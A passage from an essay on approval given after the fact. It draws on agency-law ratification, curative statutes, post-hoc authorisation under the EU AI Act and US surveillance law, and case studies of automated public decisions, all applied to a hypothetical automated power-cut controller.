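Private law has long let people approve unauthorised acts afterwards, and the law of agency sets fairly strict rules about when their approval counts. An agent acts on behalf of a principal, such as an employer, and can commit the principal to contracts if she stays within her authority. If she goes beyond it, the principal can ratify what she did.

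Suppose a storm tears a hole in the roof of a block of flats. The caretaker has no authority to order building work, and the landlord has never led anyone to think otherwise, but she hires a roofer in his name for $8,000. The landlord doesn't owe the roofer anything under that contract. But if he hears about it the next morning and agrees to stand by it, he owes the $8,000 and the roofer owes him a sound repair, just as if the caretaker had had authority all along.

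### What ratification requires

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006) summarises the American rules, and courts often follow it. One condition is that the caretaker acted, or claimed to act, for the landlord. If she had hired the roofer to fix her own cottage, the landlord couldn't adopt the contract. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* describes a case in which a marketing firm sent someone an unlawful text message, and the recipient argued that five other companies had ratified it. The court held that a company can't ratify the act of someone who was not its agent and didn't claim to be.

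The landlord must also have had the power to authorise the act himself, so he can't ratify the sale of his neighbour's house. Similarly, Congress could ratify Lincoln's military measures only because it could have ordered them. Whoever ratifies an act must also have existed when it was done. A company can't ratify a contract that someone signed for it before it was founded, although it can make a new one.

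The landlord also has to know what he is approving. A 1959 ruling cited in Justia's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification*, a California jury instruction with notes, holds that ratification doesn't bind a principal unless he knew "all the material facts". If the landlord thinks the bill is $8,000 and it is $18,000, he can refuse to pay once he finds out. PolicyRisk's *18 GCA § 20211*, a Guam statute, similarly lets people rescind a ratification they made with imperfect knowledge. But the Restatement protects only a principal who didn't realise that he lacked the facts. If the landlord agrees to pay without asking to see the bill, he has knowingly taken a risk and may have to pay the $18,000.

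He must approve the whole transaction or none of it. He can't keep the new roof under the contract and reject the price.

The landlord must also act in time. Suppose the caretaker had instead signed a contract to sell one of the landlord's cottages, and the cottage burned down before the landlord heard about the sale. He can't then ratify it and demand the full price. Without this rule, a principal could wait to see how each bargain turned out and adopt only the good ones, while the other side bore the risk. For the same reason, he can't ratify after the other side has pulled out. A fixed deadline can also make approval too late. In a 1994 case, the Federal Election Commission had asked the US Supreme Court to hear an appeal without getting the permission it needed from the Solicitor General. He approved the request months later, but the filing deadline had passed, and the Court held that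 his approval came too late.

Finally, ratification can't take away rights that other people have acquired in the meantime. If the caretaker promises a flat to one tenant without authority, and the landlord then lets it to another, the landlord can't evict the second tenant by ratifying the promise to the first.

The sources disagree about how clearly a principal has to express approval. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, an instruction for federal juries, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" to approve. Harris, in *Ratification, Constructive Consent, and the US Supreme Court*, draws a broader rule from fifteen Supreme Court cases. Under that rule, a principal who knows the material facts can also ratify by trying to take advantage of the act or by waiting too long to object. This makes sense for a landlord who says nothing while the roofer works for a week, because the landlord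 could have stopped the work. It makes much less sense for a resident of the grid city who says nothing and goes on using electricity. She can't hand back the benefit of a grid that didn't collapse, so keeping it is no more evidence of her consent than staying in his village is of the peasant's consent in Hume's example.

### Why approval takes effect from the date of the act

Once the landlord ratifies, the law treats the contract as binding from the night of the storm. There are good practical reasons for this. The roofer and the caretaker both meant to make a contract that night, so dating it from then gives the roofer the contract he thought he had. It also settles who pays for the hours he worked before the landlord heard about it, and protects the caretaker, who might otherwise owe the roofer damages for claiming an authority she lacked.

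Later approval does not change what happened. In the definition that the American Law Institute quotes, the act takes effect "as if done by an agent acting with actual authority", and "as if" implies that the agent had no such authority when she acted. The landlord's approval, like any other given afterwards, changes only what people owe each other from now on, including debts that the law calculates from an earlier date.

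The exceptions support this reading. If ratification gave the caretaker authority in the past, the first tenant in the example above would have had a valid lease before the second one arrived. The law doesn't extend the fiction that far. It backdates consequences only where that would be fair. So ratification neither faces nor solves Van De Veer's puzzle about consenting to a past act.

It also matters who approves. The landlord adopts an act someone did in his name and takes on its burdens, but he usually isn't the person it harmed. If the roofer's ladder went through a neighbour's greenhouse, the landlord's approval wouldn't settle the neighbour's claim, and might make the landlord liable for it. In the grid case, the city is in the landlord's position and the people who lost power are in the neighbour's. A voter in one of the three districts is in both positions, as a citizen and as someone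 with a possible claim.

### Fuller on curing mistakes and punishing the past

Legislatures can also backdate consequences, usually for more people at once. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller described law as a way of guiding conduct by rules. On that view, a rule for past conduct looks absurd because nobody could have followed it. But Fuller thought such rules were sometimes needed to repair things that had gone wrong.

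In his example, a new statute makes marriages void unless the person performing the ceremony puts a special state stamp on the certificate. The state's printing press breaks down and the stamps never arrive. Hardly anyone has heard of the statute, so couples go on marrying without stamps. When the legislature meets again, it passes a second statute declaring those marriages valid. The second statute is retroactive, but it makes up for the state's failure to make the first one known and possible to obey.

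Lawyers call this a curative statute. It gives the couples the legal position they thought they had. By contrast, a legislature that makes it a crime today to have married without a stamp last June retroactively punishes people for breaking a rule that didn't exist when they acted and that they can't now obey. Both statutes apply to past acts, but only the second penalizes people for having reasonably relied on the law.

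Fuller warned that a retroactive law can do harm even when it is presented as correcting only a defect of form. His example was the Röhm purge of 1934, in which Hitler had nearly a hundred people shot and then arranged a statute that made the killings lawful, as though the lack of a trial were only a formal defect.

In the grid case, if the council had debated the controller, approved it and then forgotten to sign the order, a later vote could fairly correct the mistake. Residents would get the arrangement they thought they had. But if nobody ever decided which districts should lose power first, the vote would be making that decision for the first time, after three districts had already lost power. Even correcting a purely formal mistake can hurt somebody. A man who learned that his unstamped marriage was void may have married someone else before the second statute passed, and a careful legislature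 would make an exception for him, as agency law does for the second tenant.

### Using an AI system first and asking later

Some statutes provide for permission after the fact. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), usually called the AI Act, has three provisions that let public authorities start using an AI system and request authorisation afterwards. Two concern remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by features such as their faces. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains that the Act separates live identification from searches of material collected earlier, such as CCTV recordings. Article 5(3) covers live identification by the police in public places, and Article 26(10) covers searches of recordings. The third provision, Article 46(2), covers high-risk AI systems that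 haven't had the usual check that they meet the Act's requirements.

The table compares them with the American rules on emergency surveillance for foreign intelligence, from the U.S. Code's *§ 1805. Issuance of order*.

| Rule | When officials may start first | Deadline for asking | Who decides | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5(3) | Justified urgency | 24 hours | A court or independent administrative authority | Stop at once; delete the data, results and outputs |
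| Article 26(10) | Targeted search for a suspect or convicted person | 48 hours | A court, or an administrative authority subject to judicial review | Stop at once; delete the linked personal data |
| Article 46(2) | Urgent public security reasons, or an imminent threat to life or physical safety | "Without undue delay" | A market surveillance authority, the regulator for AI products | Stop at once; discard the results and outputs |
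| U.S. Code § 1805(e) | An emergency, with facts that would support a court order | 7 days | A judge | Stop; keep the information out of legal proceedings and most other official use |

Article 5(3) normally requires permission in advance, with an exception for urgency. The European Commission's *Recital 35*, an explanatory note to the article, adds that police who rely on the exception should use the system as little as possible and explain why they didn't ask earlier. Requiring an explanation is good because it separates an officer who had no time to ask from one who had months and didn't bother. Whoever installed the grid controller would have trouble meeting that requirement.

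Article 26(10) is much looser. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the police to request permission beforehand or within 48 hours, and they don't need an emergency to ask afterwards. They don't need permission at all to identify a potential suspect for the first time from objective facts directly linked to the offence. It's hard to see why police searching recordings would need to ask afterwards in ordinary cases, since the footage will usually still be there the next day. The article does bar the police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on the system's output, which limits the damage from a search that a court later rejects.

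Article 46, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 46 Derogation from conformity assessment procedure* (2024), comes closest to the grid case. It lets a regulator allow an unchecked high-risk system for a limited time to protect life or key infrastructure, among other reasons. Only law enforcement and civil protection authorities may start using such a system before asking for permission, so an electricity company that wanted to protect its grid with one would have to ask first.

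Only Article 5(3) has much practical force as of October 2026. It has applied since 2 February 2025, although it matters only in countries whose own law allows live identification. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed Article 26(10) until 2 December 2027 for biometric systems. Systems already in service by then are exempt unless someone significantly changes their design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. So the 48-hour rule may not apply to some police forces' searches of recordings for almost four more years. Article 46 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the amendments didn't postpone its part of the Act, but there is little to seek an exemption from yet, since the requirements for high-risk systems don't apply before December 2027.

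### How the American deadline works

The American rule allows more time than any fixed deadline in the AI Act, but it is stricter in other ways. The Attorney General must tell a judge at the moment he authorises the surveillance and apply for an order within seven days. He therefore can't wait to see whether a wiretap picks up anything useful and ask for approval only if it does. The agency-law rule that stops the landlord from selling a burned cottage is meant to prevent the same kind of gamble.

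The surveillance must also end after seven days if no judge has approved it, even if no judge has refused. The three European provisions require officials to stop when an authority rejects the request, but they set no deadline for its decision. A slow regulator could therefore leave a system running for weeks under Article 46(2) without deciding whether to allow it.

Deadlines can also grow. In Justia's *1994 US Code* (1994), the same section gave the Attorney General only 24 hours.

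After a refusal, the government can't use the information in any court or other official proceeding. Officials also can't use what they learned about a "United States person", roughly a citizen or permanent resident, in any other way unless that person consents or the Attorney General approves because the information indicates a threat of death or serious injury. This is one of the few places where the person affected has a say, but her consent covers later use of the information and doesn't authorise the wiretap.

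Otherwise, none of these laws requires the agreement of the people under surveillance. A man whose face a camera matched in a railway station has no say in whether the police should have searched for him. A court or regulator decides, using standards that already applied when the police acted. The laws also don't need to make anything lawful retroactively, because officers who switch on a live system already have legal permission to start, on the condition that they ask for approval within 24 hours. The later ruling determines whether they can continue and what they can keep. In this respect the laws resemble the rules for the CATCH catheter trial.

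### A checklist for the grid vote

Agency law and the deadline statutes deal with different problems, but together they suggest questions to ask about any approval given afterwards. The table applies these questions to the vote as the city held it.

| Question | The grid vote |
|---|---|
| Did someone act on behalf of the people now approving? | Yes, if the manager installed the controller for the city |
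| Could they have authorised the act beforehand? | The city could set rules for sharing out a shortage, but couldn't give up each resident's claims |
| Do they know the material facts? | Not if they rely on an unchecked estimate of 200 deaths |
| Are they approving the whole act, including its costs? | The ballot doesn't make this clear |
| Did they have to answer before they could see how it turned out? | No, they voted a year later |
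| Would a refusal stop something or take something back? | Not as the city held the vote |
| Does approval leave other people's rights intact? | Only if residents can still bring their claims |

The answer to the first question depends on treating the manager as the agent. The American Law Institute defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under that other person's control, and the controller can't agree to anything. So the city can ratify the manager's decision to install the controller and let it cut power. It is harder to say whether ratifying that decision covers everything the controller then did, especially if the manager couldn't have predicted which districts would lose power.

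The estimate of 200 deaths causes the most trouble because it comes from the controller's own records. Suppose the controller overestimated how much electricity the city would use that afternoon. It would then have cut power unnecessarily and recorded that it had narrowly avoided a collapse. The same mistake would have produced both the cut and the evidence for it, so nobody could discover the mistake by reading the records more carefully. An engineer would have to use the raw meter readings and weather data to work out independently how close the grid came to failing.

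Small changes in the figures could change whether the cut was worth making. Suppose the cut killed twelve people and removed all danger of a collapse. If a collapse would have killed 200 people, the cut saved lives on average only if the chance of a collapse was above 6%. If a collapse would have killed only 50, the chance would have to be above 24%. Even then, the cut might have been worse than rotating the outage. A voter who knows only that a collapse would probably have killed 200 people also needs to know how likely the collapse was and whether the controller had other options.

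The manager can't avoid this by saying she never looked into the alternatives. Open Casebook's *Stockholder Ratification Doctrine*, on how shareholders can approve a breach of duty by the people running their company, says that an agent must disclose the material facts she knows, has reason to know or should know. Someone who puts a machine in charge of a city's electricity should know whether it can rotate an outage.

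Evidence can disappear before anyone checks it. The European Commission says organisations using high-risk systems will have to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months once the AI Act's rules for those systems take effect. A city that kept its logs only for this minimum could delete them half a year before a vote like this one. The U.S. Code requires officials to keep surveillance applications and orders for at least ten years.

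If nobody can establish the true figure, the city could still hold a meaningful vote by admitting it. The ballot could state that the estimate comes from the controller, that no one has confirmed it, and that rotation may have been possible. People who vote yes after reading that know what is uncertain, like the landlord who agrees to pay without seeing the bill. But if the city tells voters that the controller saved 188 lives, and an inquiry later finds that the grid was never in danger, they should be able to take their approval back, and the city would have to hold another vote.

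In agency law, a yes vote tends to expose the city to lawsuits, which might also surprise supporters of the controller who hope it will protect the city. Under the Ninth Circuit instruction, a principal who ratifies an act becomes liable for it. The city can't claim the benefit of a grid that stayed up and then tell the families of the twelve people who died that a machine did it. To be honest with voters, the city would therefore have to put on the ballot roughly how much it expects to pay if it adopts the cut as its own. Some of the 68% might have voted differently if they had seen that estimate.

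The requirements about knowledge and timing conflict. Voters can't judge the cut within 24 hours, because the engineers will barely have started work. After a year voters may have good information, but the heatwave is over and they know the grid survived. The city could avoid some of this conflict by splitting the decision in two. Within a few days of the cut, a court or independent regulator could decide whether the controller may go on choosing which districts lose power. If the court or regulator refused, or didn't answer by the deadline, the grid's engineers would take back that choice and prepare a rotation plan for the next shortage. The public vote could then wait for the inquiry, but the city should promise that vote before anyone knows what the inquiry will find.

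## Does it matter that a system, not an official, made the decision?

After Captain Little seized the *Flying Fish*, the ship's owners could sue him, Congress could reimburse him, and anyone could ask him why he did it. In the grid case, a controller rather than an official chose the three districts, and nobody can sue, reimburse or question it.

Whether a system or an official turned off the power matters for the vote, because approving an act afterwards usually involves judging someone's conduct, and voters need to know whose. The families of the twelve people who died may think it hardly matters, since the heat was just as dangerous either way.

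### Who is there to approve of?

Gross hoped that the prospect of public judgment would restrain officials, but it can't restrain a controller, because a no vote a year later has no consequences for the controller. Its designers can still change what it does by programming it to penalize every disconnection.

Unlike a controller, an official can give her reasons. Suppose a human dispatcher had cut off the same three districts. An inquiry might find that she was protecting a hospital in a fourth district, or that she disliked a councillor from one of the three. People would judge her very differently in these two cases for the same cut. The controller's log might show how much electricity the city was using and which switches opened, which helps to explain the cut but doesn't reveal a motive that anyone could forgive. Some newer systems can write a fluent explanation of what they did, but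 that explanation is another output and needs the same independent check as the controller's records.

The controller also can't apologise, resign or pay anyone. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a machine does harm and nobody seems to have had enough control or foresight to be responsible for it. In the grid case, the manager might truthfully say that she couldn't have predicted which districts would lose power, the manufacturer that it built what the city ordered, and the engineers on duty that they never touched anything.

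If a ballot asks residents to approve "the controller's decision", 68% of them can say yes without excusing anyone in particular, which hides this gap. It would be better to ask what people decided, which depends on how the controller came to select those districts.

If an engineer typed in a list with the three districts at the top, she chose those districts months before the heatwave, and the controller only carried out her choice. If she instead told the controller to lose as little revenue as possible, and it cut off the districts where people spend least on electricity, she chose only the goal, but she could have checked which districts that goal would single out.

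The hardest case is a controller that learned from years of records in a way that even its makers can't explain. Nobody chose which districts to cut off. But somebody decided to let such a controller cut off people's homes in a heatwave, and voters can approve or condemn that decision. So they have to direct any approval at the people who deployed the controller, and in this case they can only approve the risk those people took.

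### When officials can't explain their own systems

Responsibility gaps have already caused trouble in government. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) describes how Arkansas replaced nurses' assessments of how much home care disabled people needed with an algorithm. The algorithm recorded a man who had lost a foot as having no foot problems, and so reduced his care. Officials admitted that they didn't know how it worked. In court, the algorithm's creator checked one woman's case by hand and found that the system had made a mistake.

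Idaho built a similar tool. When lawyers questioned the employees who had worked on it, each said that someone else was responsible, until "everybody was pointing around in a circle".

Calo and Citron argue that such systems undermine the reason for having government agencies. Legislatures give agencies power because officials have expertise and can adapt to circumstances. Officials who hand their decisions to software they can neither explain nor adjust give up both. Calo and Citron don't want agencies to abandon technology, and they accept that officials could learn to understand their systems. They also acknowledge that the cases that reach court may be unusually bad, although many others may be undiscovered.

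Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, object that expertise doesn't entitle anyone to decide for someone else. Being much better with money than a reckless friend, for example, doesn't entitle you to manage her finances. They say the same about accuracy, fairness and efficiency. In Simmons's terms, these may help to justify a decision but don't give anyone the right to make it.

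This is a good objection to treating expertise as sufficient for legitimacy, but it doesn't answer part of Calo and Citron's argument. Expertise alone doesn't give officials the right to decide, but a legislature that gives power to an agency because its officials are experts may have made their expertise a condition of that power. It may then not have authorised them to pass the power on to a machine, and officials who did so would be like the caretaker who ordered building work without authority.

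An Arkansas judge ordered the state to stop using an algorithm to make decisions about home care. The state had to consult the public before changing its home care rules, but during the consultation it hadn't explained that an algorithm would replace the human decision-makers. People's failure to object to the new rules therefore didn't mean they had accepted automation.

Stone and Mittelstadt reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They accept that an institution with legitimate power doesn't always need new authority to use a computer, but they think it does if automation changes who holds the power or what the power is. Their example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to assess the risk that defendants will reoffend. It gave its manufacturer influence over who stays in jail before trial. Similarly, the city may have the right to ration electricity in a shortage,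 but if the controller's manufacturer decided how to weigh a death against a grid collapse, the city's authority doesn't obviously extend to the manufacturer.

### Acceptance and consent

Simmons has already explained why a favourable attitude doesn't make a government legitimate. Stone and Mittelstadt think that researchers who study automated decisions often confuse the two, and that public opinion is an especially poor guide to whether such systems are legitimate. People stop questioning something they use every day, much as Hume thought they do with governments. They also tend to see a computer's decisions as objective, and the manufacturer may keep the details secret. Public opinion is still useful because a company that fears losing customers may behave better.

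Consent would be a better basis for authority, but Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that people can often give it. Many people don't know that an automated system is making decisions about them, let alone how it works. They also often have no reasonable alternative. There may be only one provider, as when a court uses a risk-assessment program, or every provider within reach may use similar software. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can at best make a system legitimate when its decisions don't matter much.

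They add that poor people usually have fewer alternatives. In the grid city, a wealthy resident could buy a battery and solar panels and avoid most of the effects of the controller's decisions, but a tenant in a small flat couldn't. So if we rely on consent, it will be least available to the people a power cut is most likely to hurt.

However, the grid's customers would depend on a single network even if a human dispatcher ran it, so automation isn't the main reason they have no choice. Automation does make the decisions harder to understand, which matters because consent requires people to know what they are approving. Although voters don't need to read the controller's code, just as they wouldn't need to know how a dispatcher's brain works, they need to know what it is designed to achieve, which districts it tends to cut off and how often it makes mistakes.

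Even this may be hard to find out. Houston's schools used a company's secret algorithm to score teachers, and dismissed some who scored low. According to Calo and Citron, the teachers had no way to reproduce or challenge their scores, and an error in one teacher's score could change everyone else's in the district. A federal court found that this denied them due process. It said the remedy was to drop the policy, not to publish the company's secrets. The grid city could follow the same principle. If the manufacturer won't reveal how the controller ranks districts, the city can't ask voters to approve the ranking and should stop using it.

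A machine is easier to investigate than an official in one respect. Engineers can rerun the controller on last summer's data, changing one setting at a time to see whether it would have chosen other districts. Nobody can do this with a dispatcher, who may not remember or understand her own reasons. But the engineers need a copy of the version that made the decision.

### Approving a rule before anyone knows who will lose

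Automation might even make consent easier. Suppose the city asks residents in spring to let an experienced dispatcher decide whose power to cut in a shortage. Even residents who trust her can't know what they are agreeing to. Now suppose the city instead publishes the rule that an automated system will follow. The system will cut off one district at a time, for no more than an hour each, in an order drawn by lot. A resident whose mother relies on an electric oxygen machine can see that the rule endangers her mother and ask for a backup supply before anyone loses power.

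Publishing a rule can also expose its flaws. In 2013 Michigan began using a program called MiDAS to detect unemployment fraud. It spread a person's earnings evenly over three months, so someone who had worked only a few weeks could appear to have earned money while claiming benefits. The state later reversed 64% of the fraud findings it reviewed. Many people would have approved of catching fraud, but anyone with irregular work could have pointed out the problem with the rule.

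Stone and Mittelstadt think that democratic institutions can authorise automated systems in roughly the way they authorise insurers to set premiums. A parliament decides who may sell insurance and under what limits, and insurers then set each customer's premium. It could likewise set limits on an automated system and leave the technical details to experts. Stone and Mittelstadt admit that no real democracy gives everyone equal influence, but argue that imperfect authorisation still confers some legitimacy.

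If nobody can explain a particular decision, publishing the general principles may be the best substitute. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) recommends stable, published principles on what a system is meant to do and what it won't do, and a way for people to have decisions reviewed. But he uses "legitimacy" to mean that the public regards a power as rightful. On Simmons's view, Abiri's proposals would help people judge whether an institution has authority, but wouldn't give it that authority.

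A person who agrees to a rule has not agreed to everything a system does while applying it. If residents accept a lottery for power cuts and a woman's district is drawn first, she can't complain that she never agreed to lose power on that day, because she knowingly accepted the risk. But if a faulty sensor makes the controller cut off her district when there is no shortage, her agreement doesn't cover that cut. Saying after a heatwave that one cut was sensible also doesn't mean accepting the rule behind it, which might produce a terrible result next time.

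The reply is also weaker when people can predict who will lose. If the published rule always cuts power to the same three districts first, the other seven can still outvote them, and publishing the rule hasn't made it fairer. Many modern systems don't follow a rule that anyone could write down. A city that publishes only the aim of "minimising harm" has told residents almost nothing about who will lose power.

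### Relays, quarantine orders and exam grades

Governments have dealt with the aftermath of large automated decisions in several ways. Britain relied on a rule that a regulator had approved in advance, Israel passed a law after its system had started running, and England withdrew its decisions.

| | Britain, August 2019 | Israel, from March 2020 | England, August 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system determined | Who lost electricity | Who had to quarantine | Students' grades |
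| How many it affected | 1.15 million customers | Tens of thousands within days of a restart in July 2020 | About 39% of A-level grades fell below the teacher's assessment |
| Who could object | Mainly the industry, beforehand | Petitioners in court, and individuals through an appeal | Schools, on narrow grounds |
| What came later | An investigation by the regulator | Court rulings and a temporary law | Withdrawal after four days |
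| What remained in use | The relays | Tracking, under increasing limits | Calculated grades, if higher than the teacher's |

The British case is the closest to the grid case. According to *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020), by Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, lightning struck a transmission line just before 5 p.m. on a Friday. Two large power stations and many small generators then stopped supplying electricity. The system operator had enough backup to replace 1,000 megawatts, but the grid lost nearly twice that. As supply fell below demand, the frequency of the current dropped from its normal 50 hertz to 48.8, and automatic relays disconnected 1.15 million customers. They all had power again within 45 minutes.

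The Energy Emergencies Executive Committee's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020) sets out the simple rule that the relays follow. In England and Wales, they should disconnect 5% of demand when the frequency falls to 48.8 hertz. If it keeps falling, they disconnect more in eight further stages, up to a total of 60%. The industry last changed the settings in 2007, after a technical panel reviewed them. No official had to approve the cut, and none could have done so in time.

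Ofgem approved this rule in advance, but that isn't consent by the people who lost power. The rule is part of the Grid Code, a set of technical requirements that can't be changed without Ofgem's approval. Ofgem's report recommended making customers more aware that such cuts could happen, which suggests that many hadn't known. Ofgem was using powers that parliament had given it, so its approval fits Stone and Mittelstadt's idea of democratic authorisation much better than it fits consent.

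The rule also specifies how much electricity to cut in more detail than whose. Each local network company decides which areas to put in the first stage, and Ofgem found that some gave more thought than others to who would suffer. The companies had no duty to spare hospitals, and the relays generally couldn't have exempted individual sites anyway. Two hospitals lost their supply and switched to backup generators. A customer who had read the whole Grid Code still wouldn't have known whether her street was likely to lose power first, which is what matters most to people in the three districts in the grid case.

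One of the power cuts didn't follow the rule. Relays in southern Scotland were supposed to disconnect customers only once the frequency fell to 48.5 hertz, but an incorrect setting caused them to cut off 22 megawatts of demand at 48.8. Even people who had approved the rule would have had good reason to object to that cut.

Afterwards, nobody asked the public to approve the cut. Ofgem investigated whether the companies had followed the rules. The owners of the two power stations agreed to pay £4.5 million each into a redress scheme for failing to keep supplying the grid, and two network companies paid in £1.5 million between them for reconnecting customers too soon. Nobody paid for the disconnections that the rule required, because Ofgem didn't treat them as a wrong. This seems reasonable for a cut of 45 minutes. It would be much harder to defend if twelve people had died, since a regulator's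 approval of a rule doesn't show that the families have no claim.

The relays remain in service, and regulators still approve related rules in advance. The Energy Emergencies Executive Committee noted that backup power cost the operator over £270 million in 2018–19, which customers paid through their bills. Anyone who decides how much backup to buy therefore also decides how often people may lose power. Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2026), on how the operator manages this kind of risk, followed an industry consultation and a review by an independent consultant.

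In July 2026 Ofgem (2026) also approved a protocol for rotating power cuts, to take effect on 13 August. It covers cuts that the operator orders, not those the relays make automatically. Few people take part in these discussions. NESO (2026), as the system operator is now called, recorded four non-confidential responses to a consultation on changing the same part of the Grid Code. A rule approved in advance can be lawful and well tested even though hardly any of the people it affects have heard of it.

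Israel had no rule ready in March 2020, when its government used emergency regulations to let the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, search mobile phone data for people who had been near someone with the coronavirus. The Health Ministry then ordered those people by text message to quarantine. Within days, the Supreme Court ruled that the tracking would have to stop unless parliament set up a committee to oversee it. On 26 April the court accepted that the danger had justified starting the tracking under existing law, but held that the government needed new legislation to continue.

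Parliament passed a temporary law in July, and the tracking, which had stopped in June, started again. Within days, tens of thousands of people received quarantine orders. Phone data can't reliably show whether two people were in the same room or on different floors, so some of the orders were mistakes. People could appeal to the Health Ministry, but so many called that they struggled to get through. In October the State Comptroller, Israel's public auditor, reported that only about 3.5% of the contacts found by phone tracking were infected, compared with about 24% of those found by interviewing patients. In March 2021 the court limited the tracking to cases where an infected person didn't cooperate with those interviews.

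The law gave the Health Ministry and the Shin Bet authority for what they did next and set limits that courts could enforce, which a vote to approve the earlier tracking couldn't have done. It didn't give anyone back the two weeks they had spent at home because of a mistake in April. Parliament's approval of the system also didn't make each order correct, so people still needed a way to appeal.

The government cancelled school exams in England in 2020 because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to assess and rank their students, then adjusted the grades using a statistical model that relied heavily on each school's past results. It had consulted the public in April and received over 12,000 responses, which broadly supported its aims. But it didn't publish the full details of the model until 13 August, the day students received their A-level grades, which decide who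 gets into university.

About 39% of the grades were lower than the teachers' assessments. The model kept the national results close to those of earlier years, as Ofqual had intended, but it could give an excellent student too low a grade if hardly anyone at her school had done well before. She couldn't appeal on the ground that she deserved better, because schools could challenge only matters such as errors in the data. After protests and threats of legal action, the government announced on 17 August that students would instead receive their teacher's grade, or the calculated one if it was higher. Ofqual's chair later told a parliamentary committee that it had been a mistake to believe the public would ever accept the model.

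This case counts against the claim that people can easily approve a rule in advance. The public supported the aim of keeping grades comparable from year to year, then objected when it saw what this meant for particular students. Ofqual might have discovered the problem by publishing the model in May, with examples of the grades it would give at different schools. But even if people had approved it then, the student at the weak school would still have had a good complaint. Unlike the loser of a fair lottery, she was disadvantaged by other students' results.

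The government could reverse the grades because most of their effects hadn't happened yet. A grade affects which university a student can attend and which jobs she can get, so replacing it after four days prevented most of the harm. Some students had already lost their places, and universities had to find room for them. The reversal also raised the share of A-level grades at A or A* from about 28% to about 38%, which made it harder to compare these students fairly with those from other years.

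The grid city can't undo its decision in this way, but it can change the order in which the controller will cut off districts next time. A law like Israel's could specify who may set that order and how residents can challenge it. If the city had adopted a fair lottery before the heatwave, a family from one of the three districts could still sue over a careless power cut. But the city could have told them who adopted the rule, when they could have objected to it and why their district was no more likely than any other to lose power first.

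## Does later approval measure the decision, or the fact that it was made?

The grid city asked its residents about the power cut only after it had happened, so nobody knows how many would have approved of it beforehand. Support for unpopular measures often rises once they are in force. People may have learned that the measure works, which is a good reason to approve of it. Or they may have changed their opinion to fit something they could no longer prevent, which psychologists call rationalisation. Nobody can tell from a yes vote which of these happened. In the Canadian septic shock trial, more families agreed when asked afterwards, but the groups differed in too many other ways to say why. Other studies provide better evidence.

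### Stockholm's congestion charge

In January 2006 Stockholm began a trial of charging drivers to enter or leave the inner city. The mayor had promised not to introduce such a charge, but the Social Democrats agreed to the trial in return for the Green Party's support in the national parliament. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) compares six surveys, each with at least 1,600 respondents, that asked people how they would vote in a referendum on the charge. The percentages leave out people who answered "don't know".

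| Survey | Situation at the time | Would vote yes |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Trial planned | 43% |
| 2005 | Trial about to start | 34% |
| April 2006 | Four months into the trial | 53% |
| December 2007 | Charge back in force after a referendum | 65% |
| 2010 | Charge well established | 67% |
| 2011 | Charge well established | 68% |

The obvious explanation for the change in public opinion is that the charge worked. Traffic into and out of the inner city fell by about 22%, and *The Stockholm congestion-charging trial 2006* (Eliasson, Hultkrantz et al., 2009) describes the visible improvement in travel times as "pivotal" to that change.

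Eliasson's later analysis makes it hard to believe that this was the main cause. The share of people who thought the charge reduced congestion rose only a little when the trial began. It stayed the same between 2006 and 2007, while support for the charge rose by 12 percentage points. By 2011 that share had fallen to about its 2004 level, but support hadn't fallen. Even among people who thought the charge had no effect on congestion, support more than tripled from its lowest point. Among drivers who paid the charge often, support rose from 15% to 53%.

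People may also have learned that the charge did less harm than they had feared. Opponents had predicted overcrowded trains, jammed ring roads and technical failures, none of which happened. Eliasson accepts that this explains part of the change. He also points out that the referendum answered the complaint about the broken promise, and that politicians then reserved the revenue for a new motorway, which reassured drivers that nobody was punishing them. These are reasonable grounds for changing one's mind, but they came too late to explain the jump in April 2006.

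Gothenburg introduced a similar charge in January 2013. According to Hess and Börjesson (2017), in *Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing*, support there rose from 33% in a survey of 1,582 people two months before the charge to 50% in a survey of 1,426 people ten months after it began. The surveys questioned different people, so they can't show which individuals changed their minds, but the difference is much too large to be chance. Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton (2016), in *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing*, tried to measure how much each possible cause contributed, and concluded that the main one was status quo bias, a preference for whatever arrangement already exists. They also concluded that none of the change came from benefits being larger than people had expected.

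Status quo bias can also lead people to approve of a decision afterwards, but unlike rationalisation, it needn't involve self-deception. Before a road charge begins, a driver may feel that saving ten minutes isn't worth the money. Once she is used to the faster journey, she may feel that losing those ten minutes would be worse than paying, because people often mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. Her approval depends on which arrangement came first, and so is weak evidence of what she would have chosen beforehand.

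Opinion doesn't always shift this much. A month before New York began charging drivers to enter lower Manhattan, 29% of the state's voters supported the toll and 51% opposed it, according to Streetsblog Mass' *Globe/Suffolk Poll Confirms That Fewer Drivers Would Clog City's Roadways* (2026). After almost six months of tolls, Siena College (2025) found that 37% wanted to keep them and 44% wanted to end them. The opponents' lead had shrunk from 22 points to seven, although the change in the question may explain part of that. In May, the lead had been only two points. Support also fell in Sweden after the government revised the charges, according to the International Transport Forum's *Swedish congestion charges long term effects*.

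Asking people later whether they have changed their minds can't replace a missing earlier survey. In Stockholm's 2006 survey, 29% of respondents said they had become more positive about the charge that year. When the 2007 survey asked about the same period, only 13% said so. Intended yes votes had risen by 19 points, so some people must have forgotten that they had once opposed the charge.

### Changes within a few days

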